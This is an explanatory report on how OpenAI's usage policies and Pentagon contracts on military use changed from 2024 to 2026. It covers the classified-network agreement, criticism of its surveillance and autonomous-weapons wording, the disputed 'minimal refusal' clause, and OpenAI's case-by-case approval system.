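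### Whether the edit led to these deals

In January 2024 OpenAI gave software security and preventing suicide among veterans as examples of acceptable work. Within a year it had agreed to work on air defence with an arms maker, and by 2026 it was supplying a general tool for the Pentagon's whole workforce.

It is harder to show that the edit caused this expansion. The DARPA project and Microsoft's sales to government began before the edit. The Pentagon's demand for AI was also growing. It gave Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company awards of up to $200 million each, so it would probably have approached OpenAI regardless of the company's usage policies. But OpenAI could hardly have announced a ChatGPT for soldiers while its website banned military use. Most likely, the edit removed an obstacle to selling openly to the Pentagon, while the deals resulted from the Pentagon's demand and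 OpenAI's wish to work with it. OpenAI could also have removed that obstacle later, or made exceptions for particular customers.

Public records contain even less about how the armed forces used the tools. GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users by the launch of ChatGPT Mil, but that figure covers the whole platform and does not show what anyone asked a model to do. The records are also incomplete. Poulson noted that the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal purchasing rules and do not appear on the government's main spending website. The prototype agreement is one of these. Even official contract papers can be unreliable. After the Pentagon released some of its OpenAI papers in September 2026, a government lawyer said that one of them "was not the final version", according to The Intercept (2026).

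## The limits OpenAI wrote in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI set limits on military use in a contract for the Pentagon's classified networks, a statement of principles and a new version of its usage policies. The contract came first, on 27 February, and followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first leading AI developer on the government's classified networks. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the dispute to a January memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth ordered that contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which would remove any restrictions a supplier had added beyond the law. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work.

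Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

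OpenAI announced its own agreement hours after Hegseth's statement. Nolan's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that Altman had publicly backed Anthropic earlier that day. OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it wanted to calm the conflict and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. It also said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready.

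### What the classified agreement allows

OpenAI named three "red lines" for the agreement and published the contract passages that it said protected them, but the passages are narrower than the red lines.

| Stated limit | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI announced a further ban on intentional domestic surveillance |
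| No directing of autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The system will not take over such decisions where the same authorities require a person to approve them |

The contract generally allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The published passages do not include OpenAI's ban on developing or using weapons, which the company said in 2025 applied to the prototype agreement. So under the published wording, an officer could ask a model to recommend targets as long as a person made the decisions that the law reserves for people. OpenAI may have written the ban into an unpublished part of the classified agreement, but none of the three red lines is a ban on weapons.

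The stated limit rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, while the contract rules it out only where another rule already requires human control. If Pentagon policy allowed a certain weapon to fire without a person's approval, this passage of the contract would not stop a model from directing it.

OpenAI's main answer is to provide the models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. The argument is convincing for a weapon that has to work after an enemy jams its radio link, but less so for one that can keep receiving instructions from a data centre.

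The company also said it would keep control of its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around the models, including classifiers (programs that detect forbidden requests). OpenAI staff with security clearances would help the government use the system, and safety researchers would be "in the loop". On this basis, OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But the blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's arrangement also had classifiers, company engineers, and written bans on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without human involvement.

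### The surveillance wording of 2 March

The first version of the surveillance passage covered only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that that wording would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government buys from data brokers. After heavy criticism, Altman asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract.

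On 2 March OpenAI published new wording that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording also includes the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with purchased personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. The two sides had not yet formally signed the new wording when Axios reported on it.

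Altman told employees that the company should not have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A Pentagon official told Axios that the addition proved the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the official was right, the Pentagon gave up little by accepting the wording.

### Objections to the contract

The most basic complaint was that outsiders could not read the contract. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, first promised to explain its terms more fully. She later told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you", according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that only releasing the contract could settle the questions about it.

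Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded intelligence agencies, because that would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent work on the war in Iran. Carson was not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But readers could not check whether he was right, because OpenAI had quoted the new surveillance language and only described the exclusion.

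Another objection was that the limits relied on existing law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan the government may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers, and that analysing it with AI could amount to mass surveillance. Mulligan had said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept showed this was wrong, citing a declassified intelligence report and the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of Americans' location data. The 2 March wording partly answers this objection, because it names purchased data whether or not buying it is legal.

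Jain also pointed out that the Pentagon could change its own policies. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published passages clearly support this only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite by its January 2023 date. The surveillance passage refers more loosely to "applicable" Pentagon directives. Even if the contract holds the government to the current text of every rule, the government could still change how it interprets that text.

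Tillipman thinks this power of interpretation explains why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms after rejecting Anthropic's. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI defined similar limits through laws and policies that the government interprets.

The word "intentionally" drew the most detailed criticism. Intelligence agencies often collect Americans' data while targeting foreigners and call this collection incidental. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of those users were American, the military would have had sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without any "intentional" surveillance.

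Laperruque, who specialises in surveillance law, also notes that the government has long treated "surveillance" as collecting data, not searching data it already holds. A language model would be best at searching. The new wording covers the "use" of purchased data, which supports a broader reading, but the published text does not define "tracking" or "monitoring". He considers the exclusion of intelligence agencies meaningful, but asks whether other parts of the Pentagon could run searches for them.

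In its published answers, OpenAI said its safeguards, the contract and existing law made it "confident" that mass surveillance of Americans could not happen, but it did not address the word "intentionally". The digital rights group EFF described terms such as "unconstrained" and "deliberate" as "weasel words", and argued that technical assurances had never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies.

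### Whether OpenAI could enforce the limits

OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Tillipman objects that termination comes too late, because by then the forbidden use has already happened. A supplier may also find it hard to leave. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it before a replacement was ready.

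She thinks the safety stack could be the most meaningful protection, since it could block a request before any harm occurs. It could also block a lawful request, and the published passages do not make clear whether the safety stack or the "all lawful purposes" clause would then take precedence. Hegseth's memo favours allowing the lawful use. Altman told staff in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

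That hope depends partly on competitors. Altman expected at least one other company, probably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to avoid blocking too much, though it could more easily insist on its limits if its models were clearly better than its competitors' models.

### Employees and users

Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Some users boycotted ChatGPT, which helped Claude reach first place in Apple's App Store. EFF cited early reports that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by nearly 300%, to about four times the usual rate. Without knowing the usual rate, readers can't tell how many people left.

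The protests led OpenAI to renegotiate the surveillance terms within three days. The published changes did not alter the passage on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI kept the contract.

### The contract papers

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The papers include an amended OpenAI contract dated 27 February. According to The Intercept, the contract allows OpenAI engineers who help the military use the system to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

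OpenAI had presented these engineers as a safeguard. They could be one if they noticed and reported misuse, but their job is also to make the system work for its users. If they worked at a combatant command, OpenAI's staff would also be much closer to military operations than they were in the earlier sale to Africa Command through Microsoft.

The same contract has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it had received on Google and xAI. OpenAI may have negotiated something its rivals did not, but The Intercept was still waiting for the rivals' contracts for classified networks. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the signed agreement contained all three of the company's public limits.

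The most disputed paper concerns refusals, cases in which a model declines a user's request. Amendment P00003 to the prototype agreement describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as designed for national security and says they "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to a version of P00003.

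Evans said OpenAI had "never agreed" to this language. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and the government had not marked any of the released papers as drafts.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the paper was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. Days after that, the lawyer said the paper was not the final version and promised the "correct document", without giving a date. Neither side appears to have released that document.

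It is unclear from the evidence whether OpenAI accepted the clause. The signature of 6 February shows that OpenAI agreed to some version of the amendment, which is compatible with Evans's account. The lawyer's first answer supports the opposite view, but the lawyer may have been mistaken about the file. The contract of 27 February has the same heading on "Mission Models", but the government redacted all the text beneath it. Releasing that text and the final amendment would probably settle the question.

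In both accounts, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses, which fits Hegseth's January memo. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards". But the public version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, so a military customer might only want a model that handles such subjects while separate classifiers still block forbidden uses. The paper does not list the requests that the Pentagon wanted the model to accept.

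### The national security principles

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its work with armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes sessions with staff and advice from David Kris, an outside national security expert. The principles apply to its existing Pentagon work and to new deals.

In the document, OpenAI calls the principles "an evolution in our approach", driven by changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats. It says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, uses that evade the law or oversight, or high-stakes decisions, including decisions to use force, made without "appropriate human judgment and accountability".

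The principles do not "categorically exclude" offensive military operations. OpenAI argues that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose and context. In December 2024 its executives had reassured employees that the work with Anduril was limited to defence, but OpenAI now rejects the distinction between offence and defence as a general rule.

Targeting is also "not categorically disallowed". A system that automates much of the targeting process needs "heightened scrutiny", in which OpenAI considers how close the system is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. Both the old military ban and the rule that replaced it in January 2024 barred recommending targets, but OpenAI may now approve it.

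Under OpenAI's definition of human judgment, people must make informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the length of the operation and other constraints, but they don't have to decide on every action. The principles therefore seem to permit a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself within those limits, as long as the human authorisation is "appropriate".

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's February promise that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI calls the contract's restrictions "consistent" with the principles. That can be true if the contract is stricter than the principles, but then the principles would allow a later contract to drop the stricter promise.

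The principles are stricter than the published contract language on one point. They require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warn that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to check it. Laperruque had raised this problem in March, citing Lavender, an Israeli system whose users sometimes spent less than a minute reviewing each target it generated. Reviews that short would be hard to justify under OpenAI's rule, although it sets no minimum time.

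OpenAI plans to develop the principles through individual decisions, which it compares to "case law". Unlike courts, which usually publish their reasoning, OpenAI promises to share its precedents only within the company. It also says its visibility into sensitive deployments "may appropriately be limited", although in February it had promised that its technical controls would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

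OpenAI leaves the main responsibility for oversight to public institutions and says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), it offered government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. This could help them examine AI systems better, but they would also be using products from a supplier whose work they may have to examine.

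### From one rule to case-by-case approval

The approval system began before the classified agreement. By 3 October 2025, OpenAI had published a rule, effective 29 October, against using its services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". In its changelog, OpenAI described the revision as creating a universal set of policies and did not mention national security.

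OpenAI listed no exceptions to the weapons clause, and the October text did not explain how approval for national security work affected it. Customers with that approval might therefore still have had to follow the clause. The classified agreement made this uncertainty more important because it permitted use for all lawful purposes.

The usage policies in force since 20 November 2026 largely remove the uncertainty. OpenAI extended the approval rule to law enforcement and added a section that lets it grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions". Before granting one, it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exception applies only to the approved partner and use, under the approved conditions.

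| Policy in force from | Military work without weapons | Developing or using weapons |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 (probably) | Barred | Barred |
| 10 January 2024 | Allowed if it harmed nobody | Barred |
| 29 October 2025 | Needs approval if it serves national security | Barred, with no stated exception |
| 20 November 2026 | Needs approval if it serves national security | Barred, but OpenAI may grant exceptions |

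The policy does not list the restrictions OpenAI can lift. The weapons clause is almost certainly one of them, because the principles allow some targeting that the clause would otherwise forbid. The limits on domestic surveillance, decisions without human judgment and evading the law apply to "all customers and uses", so an exception cannot remove them.

The current rules are stricter than those of January 2024 for customers without approval. An officer who summarised satellite reports with an ordinary ChatGPT account broke no rule then, but would probably need OpenAI's permission now. Whether payroll work needs permission is less clear, because the policy does not define "national security purposes". The new text also requires approval for businesses that give others direct access to OpenAI's models. That could close the gap that let armed forces buy the models from resellers, although Microsoft's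 rights depend on its own agreement with OpenAI.

Individual approval has advantages over a single rule. OpenAI can treat an alarm that sends soldiers to a shelter differently from a system that aims a gun, and require technical safeguards suited to each. It can also refuse a government it does not trust, whereas the January 2024 rules treated all armed forces alike.

The drawback is that the public can no longer tell from the rules what a particular army may do. Under the military ban, anyone who learned that an army was using ChatGPT for its operations had good reason to think it was breaking OpenAI's rules. Now they would need to know whether OpenAI had approved the use and on what conditions, and the policies do not require the company to publish either.
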